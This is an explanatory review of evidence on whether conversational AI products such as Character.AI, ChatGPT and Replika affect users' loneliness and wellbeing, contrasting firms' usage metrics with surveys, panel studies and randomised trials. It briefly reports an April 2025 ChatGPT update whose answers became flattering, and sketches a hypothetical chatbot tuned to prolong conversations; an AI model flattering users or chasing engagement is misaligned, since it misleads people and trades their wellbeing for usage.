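# When usage data and wellbeing studies disagree about conversational AI products

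## What do usage data and wellbeing studies each measure?

Conversational AI products are programs that reply to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and the two main ways of finding out whether they benefit users often give different answers. The firms that sell the products have usage data, which are records of users' activity, such as visits, messages, minutes spent and ratings. Researchers, most of them at universities, run wellbeing studies, which measure how users' lives are going, usually with questionnaires on mood, loneliness or life satisfaction.

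Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters, from fictional heroes to romantic partners. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, put average use at 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, which gave a figure of 70 minutes for Instagram. PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’* reported that the company had 20 million monthly users in August 2025. But *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed adult users twice, about a year apart, found that those still using the app intensively at the second survey tended to report lower wellbeing.

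The link was weak, though, and intensity of use at the first survey did not by itself predict wellbeing a year later. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, found that heavier use overall went with higher wellbeing, but people who came for companionship reported lower wellbeing. Saying that heavy users are unhappy therefore overstates the case, and knowing that people spend 80 minutes a day on a product reveals little about how they are doing.

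### Companion chatbots and assistants

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is one that a firm sells as a friend, partner or character. An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which people use mostly for tasks and information.

These labels describe what firms sell, but people also use the products for other purposes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of the UK adults surveyed said they had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used general-purpose AI and 5% a dedicated companion product. In the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, only 11.8% picked companionship as their main reason for using the app, although 51% used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbots.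 Anand now calls the product an entertainment app. He also told themediabrain, in *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, that the company had stopped under-18s from chatting with its bots the previous November, so the 80-minute average may no longer hold.

A finding about Character.AI users may therefore not apply to ChatGPT users, who mostly want to get something done, or to the many Character.AI users who come for the stories.

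### What firms count

By mid-2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is roughly 25 messages per user per week. Totals like these measure how much a product is used. Firms choose between two versions of a product by running A/B tests, in which they give each version to a random group of users and compare what the groups do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the measures the company uses in these tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

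| Measure | What it counts | What an A/B test can show about it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly active users | People who use the product at least once in a day or week | Whether one version gets more existing users to open it; not how many new people will join |
| Retention | The share of users who come back after a set time, such as a day or a month | Which version brings more people back, within the length of the test |
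| Session length | Minutes or messages in one visit | Which version keeps people longer; not whether they stayed out of interest or because a useful answer was slow to arrive |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Verdicts from those users who press the button | Which version pleases the people who vote, at the moment they vote |
| Side-by-side preferences | Choices between two answers to the same message | Which answer people prefer on reading it, before they have acted on it |

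An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so a difference in behaviour between large groups almost certainly comes from the versions. This is stronger evidence than most surveys can offer, but it covers only what the firm chose to record. OpenAI conceded that its tests of an April 2025 update lacked the signals needed to show that the model's answers had become flattering. An A/B test also compares one version with another, so it can't show whether users would be better off with neither. A firm could use the same method to study loneliness by sending both groups a questionnaire.

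### What the questionnaires ask

The best-known loneliness measure is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. People rate statements such as "I lack companionship" from "never" (1) to "often" (4). Researchers reverse the scores for positive statements, then add up the numbers. The original has 20 items, so totals range from 20 to 80. Shorter versions are common, and Kirk and colleagues used an eight-item version.

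Two other short questionnaires cover mood. The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, has five positive statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits," and its score usually runs from 0 to 100. The PHQ-4 is a screening questionnaire with two questions on depression and two on anxiety, and its total score runs from 0 to 12. A high PHQ-4 score suggests a need for further assessment but is not a diagnosis.

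The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving is broader. In their studies of Character.AI, Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate six statements from it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), then averaged the answers. The statements include "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely", which is reverse-scored. Three of the six concern other people (loneliness, belonging and support), so someone who starts seeing less of their friends can score lower on wellbeing even if their mood stays the same.

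Researchers without access to a firm's logs have to measure use by questionnaire too, but questionnaire answers are not equivalent to usage data. The intensity score in the Character.AI studies combines daily minutes with agreement to statements such as "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots". A high score can therefore reflect fondness as well as time, which may partly explain why "heavier use" went with higher wellbeing in 2025. When asked only about minutes, participants at the start of the two-wave study gave an average answer between "10-30 minutes" and "31-60 minutes" a day, well short of Anand's 80. People may misjudge their own use, and the survey left out teenagers. The gap may also depend on whether the firm averages over everyone with an account or only those who opened the app that day.

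### From use to benefit

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company tracks how regularly people come back and takes their return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Economists call this revealed preference, the idea that what people choose when they have alternatives is evidence of what serves them. The argument has force because users know their own circumstances better than a researcher with a six-question survey does, and a loneliness scale misses much of what they get from an assistant, such as a finished tax form.

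Still, a user's choice shows that a product is good for her only if several things are true. She has to know what the product does to her, including slow effects that are hard to trace, like seeing friends a little less each month. Her wants have to be stable, because if using the product creates the appetite for it, her choice is partly a result of the product. There is some evidence of this. Kirk and colleagues found that people who spent four weeks with a chatbot tuned to seek a relationship wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who spent four weeks with a colder one. She must also have no self-control problem, so that the next morning she still approves of the hour she spent at midnight. Finally, her choice must not harm anyone else, since it doesn't reveal the preferences of, for example, a friend she no longer calls.

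OpenAI applies the inference to return visits but is wary of applying it to time spent, because it acknowledges in the same post that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. That seems sensible for an assistant. But returning is also a choice, so it is evidence of value only under the same conditions.

### Four study designs

A one-time survey measures people's use and wellbeing at the same moment. It can show that the two are correlated in that group, but not why. If people who use chatbots for companionship are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have sought one out. Researchers call the second possibility selection, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that either could explain their 2025 results.

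A panel study measures the same people more than once, so researchers can adjust for where each person started and see which change came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month panel that found links in both directions. Lonely people were more likely to seek chatbot company later, and people who sought it were lonelier later. A panel study cannot rule out a third cause, such as a divorce, that increases both loneliness and chatbot use.

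Panel studies also lose participants between surveys. The two-wave Character.AI study began with 1,182 users and ended with 439, a loss of 63%. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 to 4.41 between the waves. This doesn't necessarily mean that users became less satisfied, because the second average covers only those who returned, and people with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in their models. The order of events remains uncertain, though, because the main link they report is between use and wellbeing both measured at the second survey.

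Randomised trials avoid selection bias by assigning participants to groups by chance. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, registered a trial in which one group would hold daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days while the other carried on as usual. The results covered 12,365 French adults. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reported that the chatbot group rated the conversations as pleasant, which a thumbs-up button would have recorded as a success, but ended the month lonelier than the control group.

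A trial doesn't measure voluntary use. People who talk to a chatbot every day because a researcher asked them to might never have chosen to, or might have stopped after a week. Partly for this reason, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab paired a trial with records of ordinary use in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). What a trial can show also depends on its comparison group. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared warmer and colder versions of one model, much as a firm's A/B test would, so their trial is better evidence about how to build a chatbot than about whether to use one.

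In a deactivation experiment, people stop using a product they already use. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. They assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked the sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, but mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

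This design comes closest to measuring how people's own use affects them, but participants know that they have stopped and may guess what the researchers expect. The control group's one-day stop was meant to reduce this problem. Participant selection is a harder problem. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who valued it more or could not face two weeks without it.

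### How much is 0.1 SD?

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Dividing by it lets researchers compare results from a seven-point question and an 80-point scale. Among the Character.AI users, one SD on "I feel lonely" was 1.87 points, so 0.1 SD is about 0.19 of a point, equivalent to one person in five moving one step on the seven-point scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD takes someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile. That shift is half the size of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect, 0.2 SD.

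An average effect of 0.1 SD can still matter across a large population. If everyone became lonelier by 0.1 SD, nearly 12% of people would be above the level of loneliness that only 10% exceeded before. The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. It would be the same 0.1 SD if one person in twenty got worse by two SDs and no one else changed.

Wellbeing estimates also differ in precision. The p-value that Zhao and colleagues report implies a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD for their loneliness effect, from almost nothing to nearly twice the headline figure. Kirk and colleagues' finding of no effect is more precise. They estimated the difference in emotional health between their warmer and colder chatbots at 0.00 SD, with a range from −0.05 to 0.05, so even a 0.1 SD difference between those versions over four weeks is unlikely.

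### An invented example

Suppose a firm tests two versions of a companion chatbot, with 10,000 users on each. Version A ends every reply with a question that invites another message. Version B sometimes suggests calling a friend. After four weeks, 46% of A's users are still using the app, compared with 41% of B's. The firm also sends all 20,000 users an eight-item loneliness questionnaire, with scores from 8 to 32 and an SD of 5. A's users average 18.5 and B's average 18.0, so B leaves its users 0.1 SD less lonely. With groups this large, neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

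Version A retains more users, while version B leaves users less lonely, and both measurements are correct. Some people using B called a friend and then needed the app less. A product team that sees only the retention data will release A.

Suppose that, to save money, the firm surveys only the people who still use the app. On version A, those who stayed and those who left are equally lonely, so the average is still 18.5. On B, the people who found company elsewhere have left, and they were less lonely, averaging 17.6. The 4,100 who remain average 18.6. B's advantage no longer appears in the data, even though the people assigned to B are still less lonely on average than those assigned to A. To detect it, the firm has to survey everyone it originally assigned, including those who have deleted the app.

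## Do people who use chatbots more fare worse?

Heavy chatbot users fare slightly worse than light users in most studies that compare them. They tend to be lonelier and spend less time with other people. The main exception is the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, in which intensive users reported higher wellbeing overall. But people in all of these studies chose how much to use the product, so chatbot use may not be the cause of either result.

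### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known figures on an assistant come from a trial of ChatGPT that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab announced in March 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. Seven of the eleven authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the result.

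The nine conditions combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. One version replied in text, one in a neutral voice and one in a livelier, "engaging" voice. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. Each condition had about 109 people.

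The researchers tracked loneliness, using the eight-item UCLA scale, and how much participants socialised with real people. They also tracked emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot or feeling a need for it, and problematic use, meaning roughly use that people struggle to control or that gets in the way of their lives.

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, and even the most active averaged less than 28 minutes. The overall average adds up to about two and a half hours over four weeks. At the rate Character.AI's chief executive gives for his app, a user would reach that total in under two days.

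Participants were, on average, less lonely at the end of the month than at the start. This doesn't show that ChatGPT helped them, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. People may volunteer for a study about loneliness when they are at a low point, and many of them would feel better a month later anyway.

Fang and colleagues assigned each participant a version of the chatbot but did not set how long they talked to it. The result that drew most attention was that participants who talked longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, with more problematic use and less socialising. This held across the conditions after accounting for starting scores, but the links were small. In their joint announcement, OpenAI and the Media Lab described the link with daily use as a correlation, not cause and effect.

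Two of the four outcomes would probably correlate with use even if chatbots harmed no one. Someone who feels a need for the chatbot will open it more often, so dependence correlates with minutes of use almost by definition. Loneliness and socialising are more informative because neither measure refers to the chatbot.

### Why the abstract changed

Fang and colleagues reported in March 2025 that people who used the voice versions were less lonely and less dependent than text users at low levels of use, but that this advantage shrank as daily use rose. The joint announcement contained a similar claim about voice. It also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence, at moderate levels of use.

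The Media Lab's website now carries a different abstract for the trial, under the title *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to it, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The benefits of voice and the effects of conversation type no longer appear. The link between voluntary use and worse outcomes remains and is now the main finding.

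The website gives only the year, but the abstract with the new title is almost certainly the later of the two. When the study came out, both the announcement of 21 March and the paper's text of 25 March reported benefits of voice.

The new abstract doesn't explain the change. The most likely reason is that the March analysis adjusted for how long people spent with the chatbot. The advantages of voice appeared only after this adjustment, and time spent differed between the conditions. Adjusting for something that the assigned condition has influenced can create a difference where none exists.

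Suppose that voice makes everyone use a chatbot for twice as long and has no effect on loneliness. Someone who uses the text version for ten minutes a day is then one of its keenest users, while ten minutes is typical for the voice version. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice will appear to reduce loneliness when we compare people who use either version for ten minutes a day, because the text users in that comparison are unusually lonely and the voice users are ordinary.

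Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem, because the assignment was random. The later abstract is therefore the better guide to what the trial found, but it doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent. Each version had about 327 users, and a simple comparison of two groups that size will often miss a difference smaller than 0.2 SD, although adjusting for starting scores makes it more sensitive.

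Without the voice findings, the trial's main result rests on how much people used the chatbot, which the researchers did not randomise. For judging whether heavy use makes people fare worse, the trial is therefore in effect a short panel study.

### An example in which the chatbot has no effect

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users and no effect on their loneliness. Of these, 2,000 are lonely and score 26 on the eight-item UCLA scale, while the other 8,000 score 16. Lonely people have more free evenings, so 30% of them become heavy users, compared with 17.5% of the others.

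| | Lonely people (score 26) | Other people (score 16) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 600 | 1,400 | 19.0 |
| Light users | 1,400 | 6,600 | 17.75 |

The heavy users score 1.25 points higher on loneliness. The standard deviation of these scores is 4, so the gap is 0.31 standard deviations, about three times the effect on loneliness in the Stanford deactivation experiment. The whole gap comes from selection, because the heavy users were already lonelier before they opened the app.

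A researcher who knew everyone's starting score could remove this gap. Heavy and light users both score 26 among the lonely, and both score 16 among the others. Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, which is a strength of their analysis.

But people's lives change during a study. Suppose that 400 of the 8,000 people who were not lonely fall out with their friends in the first week. Their scores rise to 26, and half of them start using the chatbot heavily to fill the time. Of the 7,600 whose friendships survive, 1,200 are heavy users. At the end of the month the researcher looks only at people who started with a score of 16:

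- The 1,400 heavy users include 200 who fell out with their friends, and they average 17.4.
- The 6,600 light users also include 200 who did, and they average 16.3.

Everyone in this comparison started with the same score, so adjusting for starting scores can't remove the 1.1-point gap, even though the chatbot had no effect on anyone. This is reverse causation, because the loneliness led to the heavy use. Real questionnaires add another problem. A score from one day is an imprecise measure of how lonely someone usually is, so adjusting for it removes only part of the original difference.

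Reverse causation or selection seems the more natural reading of the MIT and OpenAI trial. Five minutes a day, or even 28, seems too little to crowd out someone's friends. OpenAI and the Media Lab also reported that bad outcomes were most likely among people who had a strong tendency to become attached in relationships and people who saw the AI as a possible friend. The attachment tendencies, at least, were probably there before the trial. Still, the trial can't show that heavy use is safe, because nobody in it came close to 80 minutes a day and four weeks is a short time for a friendship to lapse.

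### ChatGPT in ordinary use

OpenAI's companion study, led by Jason Phang, looked at people using ChatGPT as they normally would. The team used automated classifiers to search nearly 40 million interactions for signs of empathy, affection or support. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users about their feelings towards ChatGPT and compared the answers with the kinds of conversation those users had. The great majority of conversations contained no emotional signs.

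The team then examined heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT. It defined heavy users as the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in that mode on any given day. Even among these users, emotional conversations made up a large part of use for only a small group. This group was more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend."

In a survey by Kirk and colleagues, a third of UK adults said they had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year. The survey counts people and the previous figure counts conversations, so both can be accurate. A woman who asks ChatGPT for comfort once, after a funeral, and otherwise uses it for spreadsheets would be included in that third, even though almost none of her conversations are about emotional support.

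The classifiers could also miss someone who discusses recipes every night because he wants company. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers are imperfect. It restricted both studies to adults in the United States who wrote or spoke in English.

If only a small group uses an assistant in this way, averages across all users reveal very little about that group, as OpenAI pointed out. If loneliness rose by a full standard deviation among 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about seven million people, the average across all weekly users would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations. A large benefit to a small group would be just as hard to see in the average.

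OpenAI's study identifies a group worth tracking over time but doesn't establish that its members are worse off. A person who calls ChatGPT a friend may have lost other friends because of it, or may have had few to begin with.

### A year of surveys in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months to see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. This is the panel study that Hedrih summarised. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys.

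Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months. Between 26% and 30% had done so at all. "Social purposes" covered regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to accept a job could count as a social user. The results are therefore not specific to companion chatbots or to assistants.

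Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. The other was a broader measure of social connection, which the authors describe as more stable. The answer to which came first depends partly on the measure:

| | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Did lonelier people go on to use chatbots more for social purposes? | Yes | Yes |
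| Did people who used chatbots more for social purposes go on to become lonelier? | Yes | No significant link |

Loneliness was followed by more chatbot use on both measures, but chatbot use was followed by more loneliness on only one. The evidence is therefore stronger for the first pattern, which would make heavy users look lonely even if chatbots did them no harm.

Chatbot use may still make people lonelier. The broader measure may have missed an effect because it hardly changed from one survey to the next, which left little change for chatbot use to predict. Chatbots could also make people feel more isolated without causing them to lose friends, in which case both results would be right. But a single question is noisy, and the positive result may be a fluke. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. In what appears to be an earlier version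 of the abstract, they wrote of "consistent evidence" that chatbot use predicted loneliness, but the published version has only "evidence".

Major life events probably don't explain the study's link between chatbot use and loneliness. Participants reported events such as moving house, breaking up with a partner or having a child, any of which might lead to both. A breakup tended to precede a fall in social connection, but none of the events preceded a rise in social chatbot use. However, a list of major events won't capture a slow drift away from old friends, which could also explain the link.

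### Which Character.AI users did better?

The most detailed evidence on people who use companion chatbots comes from the Stanford survey of 1,131 Character.AI users (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It was first posted as *The Rise of AI Companions*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*.

The participants were American adults from Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. They had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and to have talked to at least three characters. Anyone who tried the app, disliked it and left within a few weeks is therefore missing from the sample.

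Each additional unit on the intensity scale was associated with a wellbeing score 0.27 higher. At a given intensity, people who named companionship as their main reason for using the app scored 0.48 lower than everyone else. The paper calls these figures standardised, but they appear to be points on the seven-point wellbeing scale, since the model's intercept is 4.57. If so, the companionship gap is about half a point, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. That is much larger than the effects in most of the experiments, which makes sense if selection accounts for part of the gap.

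Zhang and colleagues also found that the companionship gap was wider among intensive users. The coefficients imply that this is because other users' wellbeing rises with intensity, while that of people seeking companionship stays roughly flat. Each unit of intensity went with 0.30 more wellbeing for other users. For people seeking companionship, the increase was 0.31 smaller, which leaves approximately zero. The wider gap therefore doesn't mean that they feel worse the more they use the app.

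Self-disclosure, the willingness to tell chatbots personal things, shows a more worrying pattern. Each additional unit of disclosure was associated with 0.30 lower wellbeing among people who came for companionship, but 0.08 higher wellbeing among those who came for other reasons. In donated chat logs, emotional distress came up in 61% of the high-disclosure conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18%. People in distress have more distress to disclose, so here too, low wellbeing could be the cause of disclosure rather than the result.

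Both of these patterns depend on the question about people's main reason for using the app, and only about 130 participants chose companionship. The researchers also identified companionship use from the words participants chose to describe their chatbots and from the chat logs that 237 of them donated. Companionship users had lower wellbeing under all three methods, but the gap was wider among intensive users only when the researchers used the question about main reason. In the chat log analysis, intensive use was no longer associated with higher wellbeing.

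Broadly, people who used the app a lot for entertainment, curiosity or practical purposes did better. But life outside the app mattered most. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of friends and relatives people could confide in was associated with about half a point more wellbeing, roughly twice the figure for a one-unit increase in intensity. Single people scored about half a point lower than people in relationships.

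Selection can produce a positive correlation between use and wellbeing as easily as a negative one. Contented people with free time may enjoy the app more. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, so they would score high on both intensity and wellbeing. The reverse-scored wellbeing items limit this bias but don't remove it.

### Do people with few friends fare worse?

Stanford HAI's news article on the survey, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), reported that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks. The published coefficients imply the opposite. More intense use was associated with higher wellbeing, with coefficients of 0.25 for people with average networks, about 0.36 for those with networks one SD smaller, and about 0.14 for those with networks one SD larger. People with small networks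 had lower wellbeing overall, but in this survey, those who used the app more intensively had higher wellbeing than those who used it less.

In an earlier abstract, Zhang and colleagues made the related claim that the link between companionship use and low wellbeing was stronger for people who lacked human support. The published paper no longer includes this claim. The researchers tested for such a difference, found none, and showed that any difference was probably too small for them to consider meaningful.

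People whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller were about three percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, from a base of 12%. This is a selection effect in the survey's own data. It is modest, but the number of confidants is only one of many ways in which lonely people differ from others.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes reached a compatible result with 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of people's social networks and problematic use did predict it, and the full model explained about half of the variation. However, heavy use may lead to problematic use, so a model that includes both could attribute harm to problematic use that began with heavy use.

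### Character.AI users a year later

The Stanford group's follow-up should be better able to show whether heavier chatbot use or lower wellbeing came first. But Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants between the two surveys, mostly because people were no longer active on Prolific. Intensive users, the people of most interest here, were also less likely to return, with odds about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity.

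The paper's subtitle is "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction". Both steps in this claim have a problem with timing.

In the first step, intensive use leads to continued intensive use, which leads to lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues estimated this path by multiplying two coefficients. People who used the app intensively at the first survey tended to still do so at the second (0.42), and people who used it intensively at the second survey had slightly lower wellbeing at that time (−0.08). The product is about −0.03 SD and is statistically significant.

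The first number shows only that habits last. Only the second number in the path concerns wellbeing, and it compares use and wellbeing at the same moment. Use clearly came first only in the direct link from use at the first survey to wellbeing a year later, which was −0.03 and could easily be chance (p = 0.51). The models adjusted for wellbeing at the first survey, but not for anything that happened between the surveys, such as a falling-out with friends.

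Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating how much people used the app between the surveys. They blended each person's two intensity scores in different proportions and reran the analysis for each blend. More intense use was associated with lower wellbeing in every blend, which they take as a sign that the link is robust. But the link weakened steadily as the earlier score gained weight, as one would expect if low wellbeing goes with current use and past use matters little. The blends also can't show how much people used the app in the months between the surveys, because nobody measured it then.

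The second step is displacement, the idea that time with chatbots replaces time with people. Participants who used the app more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and those who spent more time with people had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two gives a path from intensive use to wellbeing of about −0.02 SD. Only the second survey asked about time with people, so the data can't show whether intensive users' time with people had fallen or had always been low. Someone who chatted more after her friends moved away would give the same answers as someone who saw her friends less because of the chatbot.

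The analysis also tests only whether chatbot use predicts later wellbeing, not the reverse. The researchers modeled later use from earlier use and characteristics such as age and relationship status, but did not include earlier wellbeing as a separate predictor. Folk and Dunn found their most consistent evidence in the untested direction, from earlier wellbeing to later use.

The follow-up shows that, a year on, Character.AI users whose wellbeing was lower than their starting point would predict tended to be using the app more and seeing people less. That makes displacement a reasonable hypothesis, but it doesn't justify the word "through" in the subtitle, and it gives little support to the idea that intensive use in one year lowers wellbeing in the next.

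Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, and the main analysis gave them an intensity of zero. Leaving them out strengthened the link between intensity and lower wellbeing from −0.08 to −0.12. Apparently, the people who had stopped were not doing as well as the trend among continuing users would predict. But the survey did not record why they stopped, and some may have done so because their lives were getting harder.

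## Does chatbot use itself cause the difference?

To find out whether chatbot use itself affects people, researchers have to change how much people use chatbots. Some studies ask people to talk to a chatbot, and others take AI assistants away from people who already use them. The results look contradictory. People feel less lonely after 15 minutes with a companion chatbot. In most of the longer trials, weeks of daily conversation either increased loneliness or had no measurable effect on it. People who gave up their assistant for two weeks also became less lonely.

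### Fifteen minutes with a companion

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reported the most favourable results. They built a companion chatbot called Jessie on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and instructed it to be creative, interesting and very talkative. They randomly assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, typing to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group chatted with Jessie after being told it was a person. Before and after the 15 minutes, participants answered three questions from the UCLA loneliness scale, scored out of 100.

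| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

A drop of about 7 points is a quarter of a standard deviation. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as another person did. But that person was a stranger chatting by text, so the experiment doesn't compare a chatbot with spending time with friends. The groups were also small, and the reported averages and test statistics are compatible with the chatbot giving anywhere from about 7 points less relief than a human conversation to about 6 points more. By the same calculation, the chatbot's 3.7-point advantage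 over YouTube could be due to chance. Its advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, although part of it arose because people sitting alone without a device became lonelier.

The table covers only 227 of the 601 people who signed up. Just over half of the sign-ups failed a check on whether they had understood the questions, but the results held when the researchers included them. The comparison with the chatbot presented as a person is weaker, because only 37% of that group believed this and the analysis dropped the rest, who may differ from those it kept.

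A larger experiment in the same paper gave 1,381 people 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among those who talked to a companion, by 2.1 points among those who talked to an assistant told to be formal and unemotional, and not at all among those who talked to a bot that could only do sums, unit conversions and grammar. Whether people felt heard seemed to matter most. ChatGPT is friendlier than this assistant, so 2.1 points may understate how much a chat with it reduces loneliness.

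### What was left the next day?

De Freitas and colleagues also asked people to talk to an improved Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Among the 314 who completed all seven days, loneliness was on average 5.9 points lower after a session than before it. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day.

People felt better after talking to Jessie, but by the next day they were about as lonely as people who had never talked to it. Their loneliness scores before each session averaged 36.6, and the reported coefficients put the control group's average at about 36. If the previous day's conversation were still helping, their scores should have been lower than the control group's. Loneliness fell over the week by about 1.4 points a day in both groups.

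The paper's wording changed accordingly. The 2024 abstract stated that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The abstract published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026 refers instead to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The title, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, is unchanged, and someone who reads only the title could easily take it for a claim about lasting loneliness. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), notes that the benefits do not accumulate across sessions.

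Some of the drop in loneliness may come from asking people the same question twice, 15 minutes apart, with a friendly chatbot conversation in between, because participants can guess what answer the researchers hope for. De Freitas and colleagues checked this by running another experiment that measured loneliness only afterwards, and people who used the companion still reported less loneliness than other participants. This suggests that the companion probably does relieve loneliness, though only briefly.

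### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a commercial companion over a longer period. They assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The games were a sensible comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone or computer and give people something to come back to each day. The researchers checked screenshots to make sure that participants did the task, which they did 6.6 days a week on average.

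After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their friendships, family relationships and community. Replika could still have a small effect, because the researchers analysed only the 155 people who finished, about 78 per group, and a comparison of that size will usually miss a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 SD. A large effect in either direction is unlikely, at least for people who use Replika because a study pays them to.

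One difference was that the Replika group scored about half a point higher, on a five-point scale, on statements such as "I want or need company right now" after one week and again after two. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. That would be good if it led people to call a friend, but wanting company is also close to feeling lonely. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant.

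The trial also shows why it is risky to rely on users' own reports of whether a chatbot has helped them. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to report that it had helped their relationships with friends and family (the correlation was 0.71 on the last day). But their scores on the social health questionnaire were not significantly linked to how humanlike they found it. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement, or people who liked Replika credited it with an improvement that hadn't happened.

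Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept using the app. A firm judging by retention would conclude that the games were far better for people, but loneliness scores had not differed between the two groups.

### A chatbot, a fellow student or a diary

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the university. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

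Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Those who chatted with Sam ended up about as lonely as those who wrote the journal, even though Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The messages fit this idea, since students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other.

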